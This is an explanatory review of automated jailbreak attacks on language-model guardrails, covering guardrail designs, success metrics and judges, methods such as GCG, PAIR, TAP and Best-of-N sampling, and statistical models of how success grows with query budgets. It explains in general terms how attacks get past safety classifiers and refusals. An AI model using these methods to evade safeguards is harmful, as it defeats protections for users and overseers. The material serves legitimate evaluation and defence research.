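# Adversarial attacks on language model guardrails under limited query budgets

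## What guardrails are and how attacks on them use queries

A guardrail is a safety mechanism that screens what goes into or comes out of a large language model, the type of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It is usually a separate classifier, a model that labels text as safe or unsafe. Developers add guardrails because safety training, which teaches the language model to refuse harmful requests, is unreliable. People keep finding jailbreaks, ways to word a request so that the model answers anyway, and since 2023 researchers have increasingly automated the search for them. An automated attack sends a prompt, uses the response to choose the next one, and repeats this until a prompt works or it reaches its limit on attempts.

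### Where a harmful request can stop

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for help with something dangerous. An input classifier can block the message before the model starts answering. If the message passes, the model may still refuse because of its safety training. If the model does answer, an output classifier can check the text and replace it with a stock refusal.

*SoK*, a survey of guardrails by Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), adds a variant that checks the model's internal states or gradients for signs of a jailbreak while the model is computing. Only someone with access to the model's internals can install it. Guardrail techniques range from keyword rules, which take little compute and are easy to get around, through trained classifiers, to full language models that reason about what the user wants.

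Some recent guardrails check inputs and outputs together. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a 2026 paper on the guardrails of the AI company Anthropic, describes one classifier that reads the whole exchange, so that it can assess an answer together with the question that produced it. In tests with human attackers, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports 2.2 times fewer high-risk vulnerabilities per attempt than with two separate classifiers, but the single classifier uses more computation. To reduce this, a lightweight first stage screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a second stage that needs more computation. The first stage can be a linear probe on the model's own internal activations. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found that such a probe did about as well as a dedicated classifier 2%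 of the model's size, with almost no extra computation. Google DeepMind independently developed a similar two-stage design, according to the research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026*.

### Getting past the guardrail and getting the answer

An attack on a guardrail alone succeeds when the guardrail labels a harmful prompt safe, but if the target is a whole system with several barriers in a row, the attack succeeds only when a harmful answer reaches the user. This requires every barrier to fail on the same attempt.

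Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DARWIN*, write the guardrail version as

$$R_{\text{guard}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\ \max_{\pi}\ C(x,\pi(x))\cdot \mathbb{1}[\,G(\pi(x)) = \text{safe}\,]$$

Here $D$ is the set of harmful requests, $\pi(x)$ is a rewritten version of request $x$, and $G$ is the guardrail's label. The factor $C$ is 1 if the rewrite keeps the harmful intent and 0 if it doesn't. Without $C$, an attack could score perfectly by turning every request into a harmless one. Because of the maximum, one successful rewrite is enough, however many others fail. For attacks on a language model, Qi and colleagues replace the last factor with a test of whether the model's response fulfils the original harmful request.

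The share of jailbreak prompts that get past a guardrail can be much larger than the share that produce a harmful answer. Wang and colleagues ran nine kinds of attack against Llama-3-8B, a small open model, with Meta's Llama Guard screening the inputs. On average, Llama Guard let 70.4% of the jailbreak prompts through, but only 22.7% produced a harmful answer. Without Llama Guard, the figure was 23.7%, so the model's own refusals accounted for nearly all of the failed attacks. On a set of 315 prompts in Bengali, Llama Guard passed 95.2%, and 4.4% of attacks succeeded with or without it.

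Passing an edited message may not be a mistake by the guardrail. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attack, Different Judge*, used general-purpose language models as guardrails and tried an edit that narrowed the request in a harmful message. The edit reversed 56% of the blocks by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But answering the narrower request might do little harm, and the experiment did not record how a chatbot would have responded. The pass rate is therefore useful for improving a classifier but is a poor measure of how much harm results.

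### What a query returns

A query is one call to the target, which may be the model, the guardrail or the combination of both. What the attacker learns from a query depends on access, and Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish three levels:

- With the model's weights (white-box access), the attacker can compute gradients, which estimate how much each small change to the prompt would help.
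- With output scores, the attacker gets a number for each prompt, such as the guardrail's probability that it is harmful.
- With outputs only, the attacker gets the model's text or the guardrail's label and nothing else.

Less feedback makes the search harder because the attacker can't tell which failed prompts came closer to succeeding. Suppose a guardrail blocks every prompt it scores above 0.5, and two candidate prompts score 0.98 and 0.80. An attacker who sees the scores knows to build on the 0.80 prompt, while one who sees only that both were blocked learns almost nothing. If 999 in 1,000 prompts are blocked, each reply carries about a hundredth of a bit of information on average. Scores rank only the prompts the attacker has sent, whereas a single gradient computation roughly ranks every possible change of one token (a word fragment that models read).

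Strong deployed classifiers typically reveal only whether they flagged the input. According to *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a paper from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), this defeats most earlier attack algorithms because the classifier flags every candidate early in the search. The institute's automated attack got a usable signal from such replies, but it needed hundreds of thousands of queries. A chatbot's written refusal gives the attacker somewhat more information, because it may hint at what triggered it.

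With very small budgets, though, the type of feedback may matter less than one would expect. Li and colleagues ran a search of at most eight queries per request against JEV, a commercial guardrail that returns probabilities. The search succeeded on 5 of 50 requests with the probabilities and on 4 of 50 with only the final decision. Against GPT-6 Astra, the corresponding numbers were 11 and 14. The probabilities did reduce the number of queries needed on JEV, where successful searches took a median of 4 with them and 6 without. The search chose from only nine phrases, which limited how much better feedback could help, so the result probably doesn't carry over to long searches.

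Feedback can also be noisy. When Li and colleagues resubmitted identical inputs, the language models serving as guardrails changed their input moderation decisions in roughly 5 to 9% of cases, compared with 1% for JEV. A single "allowed" decision from such a model may therefore be due to chance.

### Steps, budgets and success rates

An optimisation step is one round in which an attack changes its prompt in response to feedback. Each step may use one query or hundreds. The query budget, $B$, is the maximum number of queries for each harmful request in the test set, and an attack normally stops when it first succeeds or has used $B$ queries. Papers differ on which calls count towards the budget. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) counts only calls to the target, while *Break Me If You Can* (2026) also counts calls to the attacker's own language model. The narrower definition is more common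 and leaves the attacker's own computing to be counted separately.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests on which the attack succeeds within its budget. ASR@N is the share with at least one success in $N$ attempts. The average query count is the mean number of queries per request, usually with each failure counted as $B$ queries.

All of these depend on the judge, which is the person, rule or model that decides whether an attempt succeeded. Early work used a crude rule. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) adopted an existing list of about thirty phrases typical of refusals and counted any reply without one of them as a success. This rule counts gibberish as a success and a fully harmful answer containing the word "illegal" as a failure.

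Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, compared six automatic judges with the majority vote of three human experts on 100 prompts and responses. Three of the six show the range:

| Judge | Agreement with experts | Harmless replies counted as successes | Real successes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 16% | 7% |
| Refusal-phrase rule | 80% | 23% | 16% |
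| Llama Guard | 76% | 7% | 47% |

Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard because they think a judge should above all avoid false successes. The choice is defensible, but their success rates are probably low compared with those in a paper that used GPT-4. It also means that the same classifier can be the guardrail in one paper and the judge in another. Attacks that search until the judge first reports success have a further problem, because every query is another chance for the judge to be wrong. Nasr and colleagues, who think model-based judges can be manipulated in the same way as guardrails, checked all their successful attacks by hand.

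Three public test sets supply most of the harmful requests. AdvBench comes from the 2023 paper by Zou, Wang and colleagues, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. HarmBench, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues published in 2024, is a standardised framework for comparing automated attacks, and includes a judge as well as requests. Some papers report a "HarmBench ASR" on AdvBench requests, which means they used HarmBench's judge to score the responses to those requests. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful behaviours, ten in each of ten categories such as physical harm and disinformation, and a matching set of benign requests for measuring false alarms.

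An average over such a set can hide large differences between subjects. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk on UK AISI's testing, reports that getting past the safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content.

### The attacks

The simplest attack is repeated sampling, or Best-of-N, which sends many random variations of a request and keeps any that work. It doesn't use failed attempts to choose later ones, so it needs feedback only to know when to stop.

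Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced, requires access to the model's weights. It appends a string of tokens to the request and adjusts that string to minimise $-\log p(\text{target opening} \mid \text{prompt})$, where the target opening is the start of a reply that agrees to the request. This relies on the theory that a model which has started to comply will usually continue. At each step, the attack uses gradients to shortlist promising token replacements, computes the exact loss for a random batch of them, and keeps the best one. A standard run has 500 steps with a batch of 512, or about 256,000 queries per request. The resulting strings are mostly nonsense to a human reader, but Zou and colleagues found that some also worked on commercial models whose weights they did not have.

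PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), from Chao and colleagues, needs only the target's outputs and produces readable prompts. A second language model, the attacker, writes a prompt, then tries to improve it using the target's reply and the judge's score. Several streams of this process can run in parallel, and $N$ streams of $K$ steps use at most $N \cdot K$ queries. The default is 30 streams of 3 steps, for a maximum of 90 queries, so PAIR favors many short streams over a few long ones.

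TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) extends PAIR. The attacker model writes several variations at each step, an evaluator model discards the unpromising ones before they reach the target, and the best of those sent become the starting points for the next step. In *Tree of Attacks*, Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023) tested the method without branching and without pruning. With GPT-4 Turbo as the target, the success rate fell from 84% to 48% without branching. Without pruning, it stayed within 12% of the full method's, but the attack needed nearly twice as many queries.

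AutoDAN-Turbo discovers general attack strategies itself and stores them in a strategy bank for reuse on later requests. This reuse can save queries, an advantage that PAIR and TAP lack because they start afresh on each request. Qi and colleagues describe AutoDAN-Turbo as mainly picking a single strategy for each prompt. Some later methods that use a strategy bank combine several.

### Why queries run out

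Price only weakly limits the number of queries in attacks on a classifier alone. UK AISI spent about $330 on 660,000 queries against Anthropic's classifiers and about $210 on 800,000 against OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5, which is well under a tenth of a cent per query. Costs grow faster when an attacker tests many methods on many requests. Running 200 strategies on the 100 JailbreakBench behaviours takes 20,000 calls for each target, and *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) treats such brute force as unrealistically expensive for both ordinary attackers and evaluators.

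Time and rate limits also restrict an attacker's queries. Providers commonly cap how many calls an account can make per minute, and some guardrails are slow even without a cap. Li and colleagues' small search took about 200 seconds against JEV and about 1,600 seconds against GPT-6 Astra.

The risk of detection probably matters most to a real attacker. UK AISI used accounts that were exempt from enforcement, and it notes that repeated flags on standard accounts would likely have led to a ban. If so, an attacker mainly has to limit the number of blocked queries, and a search that is often blocked will reach that limit quickly, even if each call costs little.

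Researchers mostly test with small budgets. *JailbreakSkill* (2026) allows 10 target calls per request, and Qi and colleagues allow 60. Nasr and colleagues object to such limits. They argue that a defence is not secure if a few days of computing can break it, and that an evaluation should test whether it can be broken at all. With large resources, they broke most of the 12 defences they examined more than 90% of the time. This is a good argument against calling a guardrail robust just because it survived 60 queries. But the effort needed to break a guardrail still matters to whoever runs it, because the attacks they face will often be low-effort ones.

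An attacker with $B$ queries for each request can try several strategies or keep improving one prompt. Trying several is better when strategies fail for different reasons, since one may work where another has no chance. Improving one prompt is better when the replies show how to change it, which a bare "blocked" often doesn't.

The way an attacker varies its queries can matter a lot, even at a fixed budget. In *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of repeated sampling, going from 1 query to 100 against the same model and defence raised the attack success rate (ASR) by 62.3 percentage points with one kind of variation and by 3.0 points with random character changes. Extra queries do not always help much. The refinement method in *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026) averaged an ASR of 84.4% on five open models with 10 queries and 86.8% with 40. But on Claude Haiku 5.5, which was harder to attack,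 its ASR rose from 14% with 5 queries to 31% with 40.

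## How the chance of success grows with repeated attempts

Repeated sampling is the easiest attack to analyse, because no attempt depends on an earlier one. Suppose that each attempt on a particular request succeeds with probability $p$. One attempt fails with probability $1-p$, all $N$ fail with probability $(1-p)^N$, and so

$$P(\text{at least one success in } N) = 1-(1-p)^N$$

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^N$. While $Np$ is small, this is close to $Np$, so doubling the number of attempts nearly doubles the chance. The gains shrink later because an extra attempt matters only if all the earlier ones failed. With $p = 0.01$, an attack has an even chance of success after 69 attempts and needs 299 for a 95% chance. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, use the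 same $p$ to warn about comparing success rates measured with different numbers of attempts. The attack's success rate is 1% with one attempt and about 60% with 90, although the chance per attempt is unchanged.

The probability $p$ covers everything that can vary between two attempts: the wording of the prompt, the reply that the target samples, and sometimes the judge's verdict. If nothing varies, repeating the attempt doesn't help. *Depth, Not Breadth* reports that one of its own attacks sent an identical prompt 100 times to a model at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most likely next token. The replies differed only through numerical noise in the server, so the 100 attempts amounted to one, although each reply looked normal on its own. The fix was to raise the temperature to 1 and rerun everything. The paper now recommends reporting the number of distinct replies per request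 divided by $N$, which should be close to 1. A guardrail that answers with a stock refusal also lowers this number, so a low value is a warning sign but doesn't prove that the attempts were redundant.

The formula also applies to the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, an attack that never works will still be counted as successful on 63% of requests within 100 attempts. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unaltered AdvBench requests to Llama 2 7B, each 100 times. A rule that checks for refusal phrases found at least one success on every request, while a language model applying stricter criteria found one on half of them. Some of the replies were incoherent or unrelated to the request. The stricter figure may also be too high, because it too depends on the highest-scoring of 100 replies.

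### Why the spread between requests matters

For a test set of $n$ requests, each with its own probability $p_i$, the expected success rate is the average of the individual curves:

$$\text{ASR@}N = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^N\right]$$

Two attacks with similar success rates at $N = 1$ can have very different curves, and the better attack at $N = 1$ can be the worse one at larger $N$. Suppose attack A succeeds with $p = 0.10$ on every request, while attack B succeeds with $p = 0.9$ on 40% of requests and never on the rest.

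| Attempts per request | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 36% |
| 2 | 19% | 39.6% |
| 5 | 41% | 40% |
| 10 | 65% | 40% |
| 60 | 99.8% | 40% |

B has almost nothing left to gain after its second attempt. A overtakes it at the fifth and ends up succeeding on nearly everything.

Putting a test set's average into the formula for one request overestimates ASR@N for $N > 1$ if $p$ varies between requests, because any such variation lowers ASR@N for a given average. B's ASR@1 is 36%, so the formula gives $1-0.64^5 \approx 89\%$ after five attempts, but the actual figure is 40%.

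Something close to this example happens with real guardrails. *Depth, Not Breadth* tested two attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, using 100 requests and a guardrail that normalised the text and then ran a classifier on it. One attack wraps the request in a fixed coding task and sends the same prompt every time, while the other makes new random character changes on each attempt.

| Classifier | Attack | N = 1 | N = 10 | N = 100 |
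|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | Fixed coding prompt | 26.3% | 52.9% | 58% |
| WildGuard | Random character changes | 6.3% | 36.1% | 78% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Fixed coding prompt | 2.9% | 5.3% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Random character changes | 1.6% | 8.7% | 23% |

Against both classifiers, the fixed prompt leads at first but later loses its lead. The decisions of Llama Guard 3 alone, without the normalising step, show why most clearly. The fixed prompt got through on all 100 attempts for 10 requests, on some attempts for 4, and on none for 86. If a classifier always gives the same input the same label, repeating the prompt doesn't change the result. With character changes, a much smaller share of prompts got through (2.6%, compared with 13.2% for the fixed prompt), but at least one got through for 53 requests, compared with 14 for the fixed prompt.

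However, the model then refused many of the scrambled prompts that passed, and the two attacks produced harmful answers on 16 and 13 requests. With a test set of 100, that difference is too small to rank the attacks.

### The Beta model

Testing 1,000 attempts on every request takes a lot of compute, so evaluators want to predict the result from fewer attempts. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose a method for this, called SABER, in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They assume that each request has a fixed probability $p_i$ that an attempt succeeds, that attempts on the same request are independent given $p_i$, and that the values of $p_i$ across the test set follow a Beta distribution.

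The Beta distribution is a family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1, with density proportional to $p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}$ and mean $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. If $\alpha$ is below 1, requests pile up near $p = 0$, and if $\beta$ is below 1, they pile up near $p = 1$. Averaging $(1-p)^N$ over this distribution gives the share of requests on which all $N$ attempts fail:

$$1-\text{ASR@}N = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)}$$

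Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For large $N$ the second ratio is close to $N^{-\alpha}$, which gives the scaling law

$$\text{ASR@}N \approx 1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

The failure rate across all requests falls as a power of $N$, even though the chance of failure on any one request falls exponentially. The power law arises entirely because $p$, the chance of success per attempt, varies between requests. After $N$ attempts, the requests without a success are mostly those with $p$ below about $1/N$, and if $p$ follows a Beta distribution, the share of such requests is roughly proportional to $N^{-\alpha}$.

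The speed therefore depends on $\alpha$. Halving the failure rate takes $2^{1/\alpha}$ times as many attempts, which is 4 times as many for $\alpha = 0.5$ and 76 times as many for $\alpha = 0.16$. (At one point Feng and colleagues write that a small $\alpha$ means fast growth. Their own formula gives the opposite.)

To use the method, an evaluator runs $n$ attempts on each request, counts the successes and finds the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make those counts most likely. The version that usually worked best then starts from the measured ASR@n and uses only $\alpha$ to extend the curve:

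$$\text{ASR@}N \approx 1-(1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Suppose an attack has succeeded on 77% of requests after 100 attempts, and the fitted $\alpha$ is 0.37. Then $(100/1000)^{0.37}$ is about 0.43, and the predicted ASR@1000 is $1-0.23\times0.43$, or about 90%. These numbers are close to those for one of the real attacks, random text changes against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, which had a measured ASR@1000 of 92.6%.

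An alternative is to estimate each $p_i$ as the observed share of successes and put that into the formula for one request. This works badly because a request with 0 successes in 100 attempts gets $p_i = 0$ and is therefore predicted never to succeed. As a result, predicted ASR@1000 can barely exceed the measured ASR@100. For the same attack on GPT-4.1-mini, this method predicted 77.2%.

Feng and colleagues tested the predictions on 159 HarmBench requests, using three attacks, two models and two judges. They collected 10,000 real attempts per request for each combination. From 100 attempts, SABER predicted ASR@1000 with a mean absolute error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simple method. The paper's introduction gives the error as 1.25, but the abstract and the average of the twelve rows in the results table both give 1.66. The largest error was 6 points. Nine of the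 twelve predictions were too low, which would lead a defender to underestimate the risk.

Much smaller samples are sometimes enough to predict success over fewer attempts. For Jailbreak-R1, a model trained to write jailbreaks, ten attempts per request on GPT-4.1-mini gave a predicted success rate within 50 attempts (ASR@50) of 93.05%, close to the measured 93.3%. The simple method predicted 70.6%.

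The law also gives an estimate of how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a given success rate. With random text changes against Llama-3.1-8B, reaching 95% success took 484 attempts per request. SABER's estimate, based on 200 attempts, was 466. The other two estimates were off by 12% and 19%.

An evaluator with a fixed total number of attempts often learns more by testing more requests than by making more attempts on each. In a simulation with 10,000 total attempts, Feng and colleagues got the most precise estimate of $\alpha$ from about ten attempts on each of 1,000 requests. HarmBench has fewer than 1,000 requests, so an evaluator using it has to put the remaining attempts into extra tries on each request.

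All of these tests targeted models without a guardrail or even a system prompt. Success probabilities may be distributed quite differently when a guardrail is present.

### Two real attacks that changed places

Feng and colleagues tested ADV-LLM, a language model trained to write suffixes that make a target comply, against GPT-4.1-mini. With one attempt, it succeeded more often than random text changes, which only scramble letters and capitals. With 15 attempts, the random changes were ahead, and with 1,000 their success rate was 92.6%, compared with 75.2% for ADV-LLM.

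The fitted parameters explain why. They are $\alpha = 0.16$ and $\beta = 0.44$ for ADV-LLM, and $\alpha = 0.37$ and $\beta = 2.14$ for the random changes, which imply success rates of 27% and 15% on the first attempt. Under the Beta model, the chance that the next attempt works after $N$ failures is

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta+N}$$

After ten failures, the chance of success is 1.5% for ADV-LLM and 3.0% for the random changes. ADV-LLM succeeds quickly on the requests where it can succeed, so a run of failures is strong evidence that the current request isn't one of them. Ten failures with random changes are weaker evidence of this. An evaluator who tests with one attempt will therefore recommend the wrong attack for a budget of 100 attempts, and testing with 1,000 attempts will be misleading for a budget of two or three.

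Rankings can also flip when attacks that were first compared on different budgets are given equal ones. Nguyen and colleagues first compared a method that repeatedly rewrites the request, using up to 25 replies, with a fixed fictional scenario that got one reply. On the open model Vicuna, the rewriting method led by 32 points, but it trailed by 50 when both could use five replies. The second comparison also cut the rewriting method from five parallel searches to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole change.

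### Does the power law hold?

The 2024 paper that introduced Best-of-N jailbreaking had already found a power law by fitting curves to data, and the Beta model supplied a reason for it. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the law is only approximate. If it held, the exponent would settle at one value. Biroli ran 10,000 attempts on each of 400 AdvBench requests against Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and measured the exponent at different points on the curve with two automatic judges:

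| Judge | N = 30 | N = 100 | N = 300 | N = 1,000 | N = 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.65 |

At an exponent of 0.33, doubling the attempts removes 20% of the remaining failures. At 0.89 it removes 46%.

Some rise is compatible with a Beta distribution, whose exponent starts lower and levels off at $\alpha$ once $N$ is well above $\beta$. But here the exponent is still climbing at 3,000. Biroli explains this with a different spread across requests, in which the logarithm of $p$ follows a bell curve. If $E = -\ln p$ has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the failure rate is approximately the average of

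$$\exp\left(-N e^{-E}\right)$$

over that bell curve. Extremely hard requests are rarer than under any Beta distribution, and at very large $N$ the exponent grows roughly as $(\ln N)/\sigma^2$ without ever settling. The underlying model borrows from the physics of glasses and treats $E$ as the height of a barrier that each attempt has a chance of crossing. It has five parameters because it also covers several replies to the same prompt.

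The log-normal version predicted better at long range than the Beta model. Its predictions of the failure rate were typically off by a factor of 1.07, compared with 1.72 for the Beta model, when fitted on 100 prompt variations and extrapolated to 10,000 using the HarmBench classifier's labels. With Granite Guardian's labels, the factors were about 1.2 and 1.9.

This conflicts less with SABER's good results than it seems to. Feng and colleagues measured errors in percentage points of ASR and stopped at 1,000 attempts. If the true failure rate is 5%, a prediction 1.72 times as high is 8.6%, an error of less than four points. The Beta model may be accurate enough for an evaluator who wants to know whether an attack succeeds on 91% or 95% of requests. The difference matters more to someone who needs to know how many requests remain safe after 10,000 attempts. A rising exponent would also help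 explain why SABER's predictions were mostly too low, since a fixed exponent predicts too many failures at large $N$.

The size of the drift is uncertain because most of the experiments used small language models and added random noise to the model's numerical representation of the prompt, which requires access to the weights. A smaller run with character changes supported the general form of the mathematical model but did not reach 10,000 attempts.

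The Granite Guardian labels are also poor evidence about the hardest requests. In a blind check of 500 replies from the smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Biroli agreed with an estimated 14% of Granite Guardian's positive labels and 79% of the HarmBench classifier's. On the 20 hardest requests, only 2 of the 97 replies that Granite Guardian alone had flagged were harmful. Granite Guardian's row in the table may therefore partly reflect false positives on the hardest requests. But the exponent also rises with the stricter judge, so the drift is probably real.

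Halder and colleagues reported in 2026 that at still larger $N$ the power law gives way to exponential decay of the failure rate. Biroli attributes this to the size of the test set. Once the attack has succeeded on nearly all requests but the hardest, the failure rate is that request's $(1-p)^N$ divided by the number of requests. On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with Granite Guardian's labels, the measured curve departed from the predicted curve in this way. The departure came at a larger $N$ for larger random subsets of the requests, as expected if the cause is the test set rather than the model.

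### Requests that never succeed

Under both the Beta and the log-normal models, every request has some positive $p$, so ASR@N approaches 100% as N grows. In the worked example, however, attack B stays at 40%.

*Depth, Not Breadth* found that many requests seemed to resist repeated attacks when the model was defended by SAGE, which has it assess the request before answering in the same reply. After 100 attempts with the coding prompt, the attack had never succeeded on 33 of 100 requests with Llama-3.1-8B, 78 with Qwen2.5-7B and 85 with Gemma-2-9B.

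The natural repair is a zero-inflated model, in which a share $\pi$ of requests has $p = 0$ and the rest follow a Beta distribution. Feng and colleagues give this version in an appendix:

$$\text{ASR@}N \approx (1-\pi)\left(1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}\right)$$

The curve then levels off at $1-\pi$. Yet even this did not fit the SAGE data:

| Model with SAGE | Measured ASR@100 | Fitted ASR@100 | Projected ASR@1000 |
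|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 55.3% | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22% | 18.9% | 21.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 15% | 9.3% | 14.4% |

For all three models, the projection for 1,000 attempts is lower than what the attack had already achieved with 100. *Depth, Not Breadth* attributes this to a split between requests that succeed on nearly every attempt and a long tail that rarely succeeds, and draws no conclusion about budgets above 100. Its fit matched averages and variances, whereas SABER maximises the likelihood of the counts, so the fitting procedure may explain part of the error. But the plain Beta model also had trouble with such splits in goodness-of-fit tests by Feng and colleagues. Nine of twelve combinations passed, and the paper links the failures to an excess of requests with $p$ near 0 or near 1.

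A request that never succeeds in testing may still have a nonzero chance of success. With $p = 0.001$, there is a 90% chance of seeing no success in 100 attempts, and even with $p = 0.03$ the chance is about 5%. Longer runs can rule out smaller values of $p$, but they can't show that it is zero. In the 10,000 attempts on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Biroli found no success on 4 of the 400 requests according to Granite Guardian, 25 according to the HarmBench classifier, and 43 if both had to agree on the same reply. Under the log-normal model, these requests are very hard rather than impossible, but the data are consistent with either. A true zero is more plausible when a mechanism would explain it, such as a classifier that always gives the same prompt the same label.

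The two objections to the Beta model pull in opposite directions. If the exponent keeps rising, a forecast with a fixed exponent is too low, and if some requests are truly impossible, a forecast that tends to 100% is eventually too high. An evaluator can't know in advance which error is larger. Within the range already tested, though, no model is necessary. If $k$ of $M$ recorded attempts on a request succeeded, the chance that a random selection of $N$ of them contains a success is exactly

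$$1-\binom{M-k}{N}\Big/\binom{M}{N}$$

For example, 3 successes in 100 attempts give an estimated 27% chance of at least one success in $N = 10$ attempts. Averaging this estimate over all requests gives the curve up to $N = M$, the number of attempts made per request. The evidence supports extending the curve about tenfold past that point for simple attacks on models without a guardrail, but there is little evidence for extending it further or in other settings.

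### Attacks that learn from feedback

All of these models treat attempts on a request as interchangeable, so that attempt 50 is as likely to succeed as attempt 1. The whole purpose of iterative refinement is to make attempt 50 better. For such an attack the formula becomes

$$P(\text{success within } N) = 1-\prod_{t=1}^{N}(1-h_t)$$

where $h_t$ is the chance that attempt $t$ succeeds given that all earlier ones failed. If feedback raises $h_t$ from 2% to 5%, 10% and then 20%, four attempts succeed with probability 33%. Four independent attempts at 2% would give 8%. The chance can also fall, for instance when a search commits itself to an unhelpful prompt and spends the rest of its budget on small changes to it.

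Many queries in an adaptive attack have almost no chance of success and are made only to gather information. Nearly all of GCG's queries, for example, compare candidate suffixes. A Beta model fitted to the first thousand queries of UK AISI's long search against deployed classifiers would have predicted a success rate near zero at any query budget. For this reason, Biroli excludes GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR from the log-normal model, and Nguyen and colleagues give the same caveat for the basic formula.

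A published success curve doesn't show whether an attack's later attempts benefit from its earlier ones. The refinement method in *Diagnose Before You Refine* raised its success rate on Claude Haiku 5.5 from 14% with 5 queries to 31% with 40. If every request were equally hard and each block of 5 queries independent, the rate with 40 queries would have been 70%. Later refinements may be worse than fresh starts, or the easy requests may have succeeded early and left the hard ones, which would flatten the curve even if each refinement helped. Telling these explanations apart requires a control that uses the same number of queries on fresh starts for the same requests.

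Parts of an adaptive attack can still be independent. PAIR's parallel streams don't share information, so if a stream of three steps succeeds on a request with probability $q$, then $S$ streams succeed with probability $1-(1-q)^S$, and the spread of $q$ across requests affects the curve just as the spread of $p$ did. TAP's branches aren't independent, because they grow from the same earlier prompts and compete for places in the next round. Requests also stop being independent of one another when a method adds to a strategy bank as it works through a test set. Its chance of success on one request then depends on which requests came before, so shuffling the test set can change its success rate.

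## Counting costs and comparing attacks fairly

A success curve plotted against the number of queries doesn't show how much compute each attack uses per query. An attack that makes random text changes uses little more than the target needs to read a prompt and write a reply. PAIR also runs an attacker model to write each prompt, and a single step of GCG runs the target on hundreds of candidate suffixes.

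Costs can differ even within one attack, so the unit of cost can change which attack is most efficient. A model must process a new prompt before it replies, but it can reuse that work for a second reply to the same prompt. Biroli writes the cost of $N$ prompts with $M$ replies each as $N(r+M)$, where $r$ is the cost of processing one prompt relative to the cost of one reply. If all queries cost the same, the attacker should ask for only one reply per prompt, because a new prompt adds more variation than a repeated one. In Biroli's fitted model, the best number of replies per prompt is about four if processing a prompt costs as much as a reply, and about nine if it costs four times as much.

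### Measuring cost in computation

One candidate for a common unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step inside a computer. A model with $N$ parameters needs about $2NL$ FLOPs to process $L$ tokens, and computing a gradient adds roughly twice as much again. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, used this rule to put three attacks on the same scale: PAIR, GCG and a template attack, which picks at random from eight fixed ways of wrapping or encoding a request. The costs per step are

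$$c_{\text{template}} = 2N_M L_{\text{gen}} + 2N_J L_J$$

$$c_{\text{PAIR}} = c_{\text{template}} + 2N_A L_A$$

$$c_{\text{GCG}} = 131\cdot 2N_M L_{\text{opt}} + 2N_M L_{\text{gen}} + 2N_J L_J$$

The subscripts $M$, $J$ and $A$ stand for the target model, the judge and the attacker model. $L_{\text{gen}}$ is the length of the target's reply, $L_J$ and $L_A$ are the lengths of text that the judge and the attacker model process, and $L_{\text{opt}}$ is the length of the request plus GCG's suffix. The factor 131 is the sum of 128 forward passes, one for each candidate suffix, and one gradient computation, which Ehghaghi and colleagues count as three forward passes.

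Suppose the target and the judge both have 8 billion parameters, the request with its suffix is 100 tokens long, the reply is 250 tokens, and the judge reads 2,000 tokens. These lengths are typical of the experiments. A template step then uses 36 trillion FLOPs (TFLOPs), and a GCG step uses about 246, nearly seven times as much. But the judge accounts for 32 of the 36 TFLOPs in the template step. Without the judge, a GCG step uses 53 times as much compute as a template step. Counting the judge's compute is defensible, since an automated attack needs some way to recognise success, but it makes attacks that need little compute look more demanding than they would be for a person who reads the replies.

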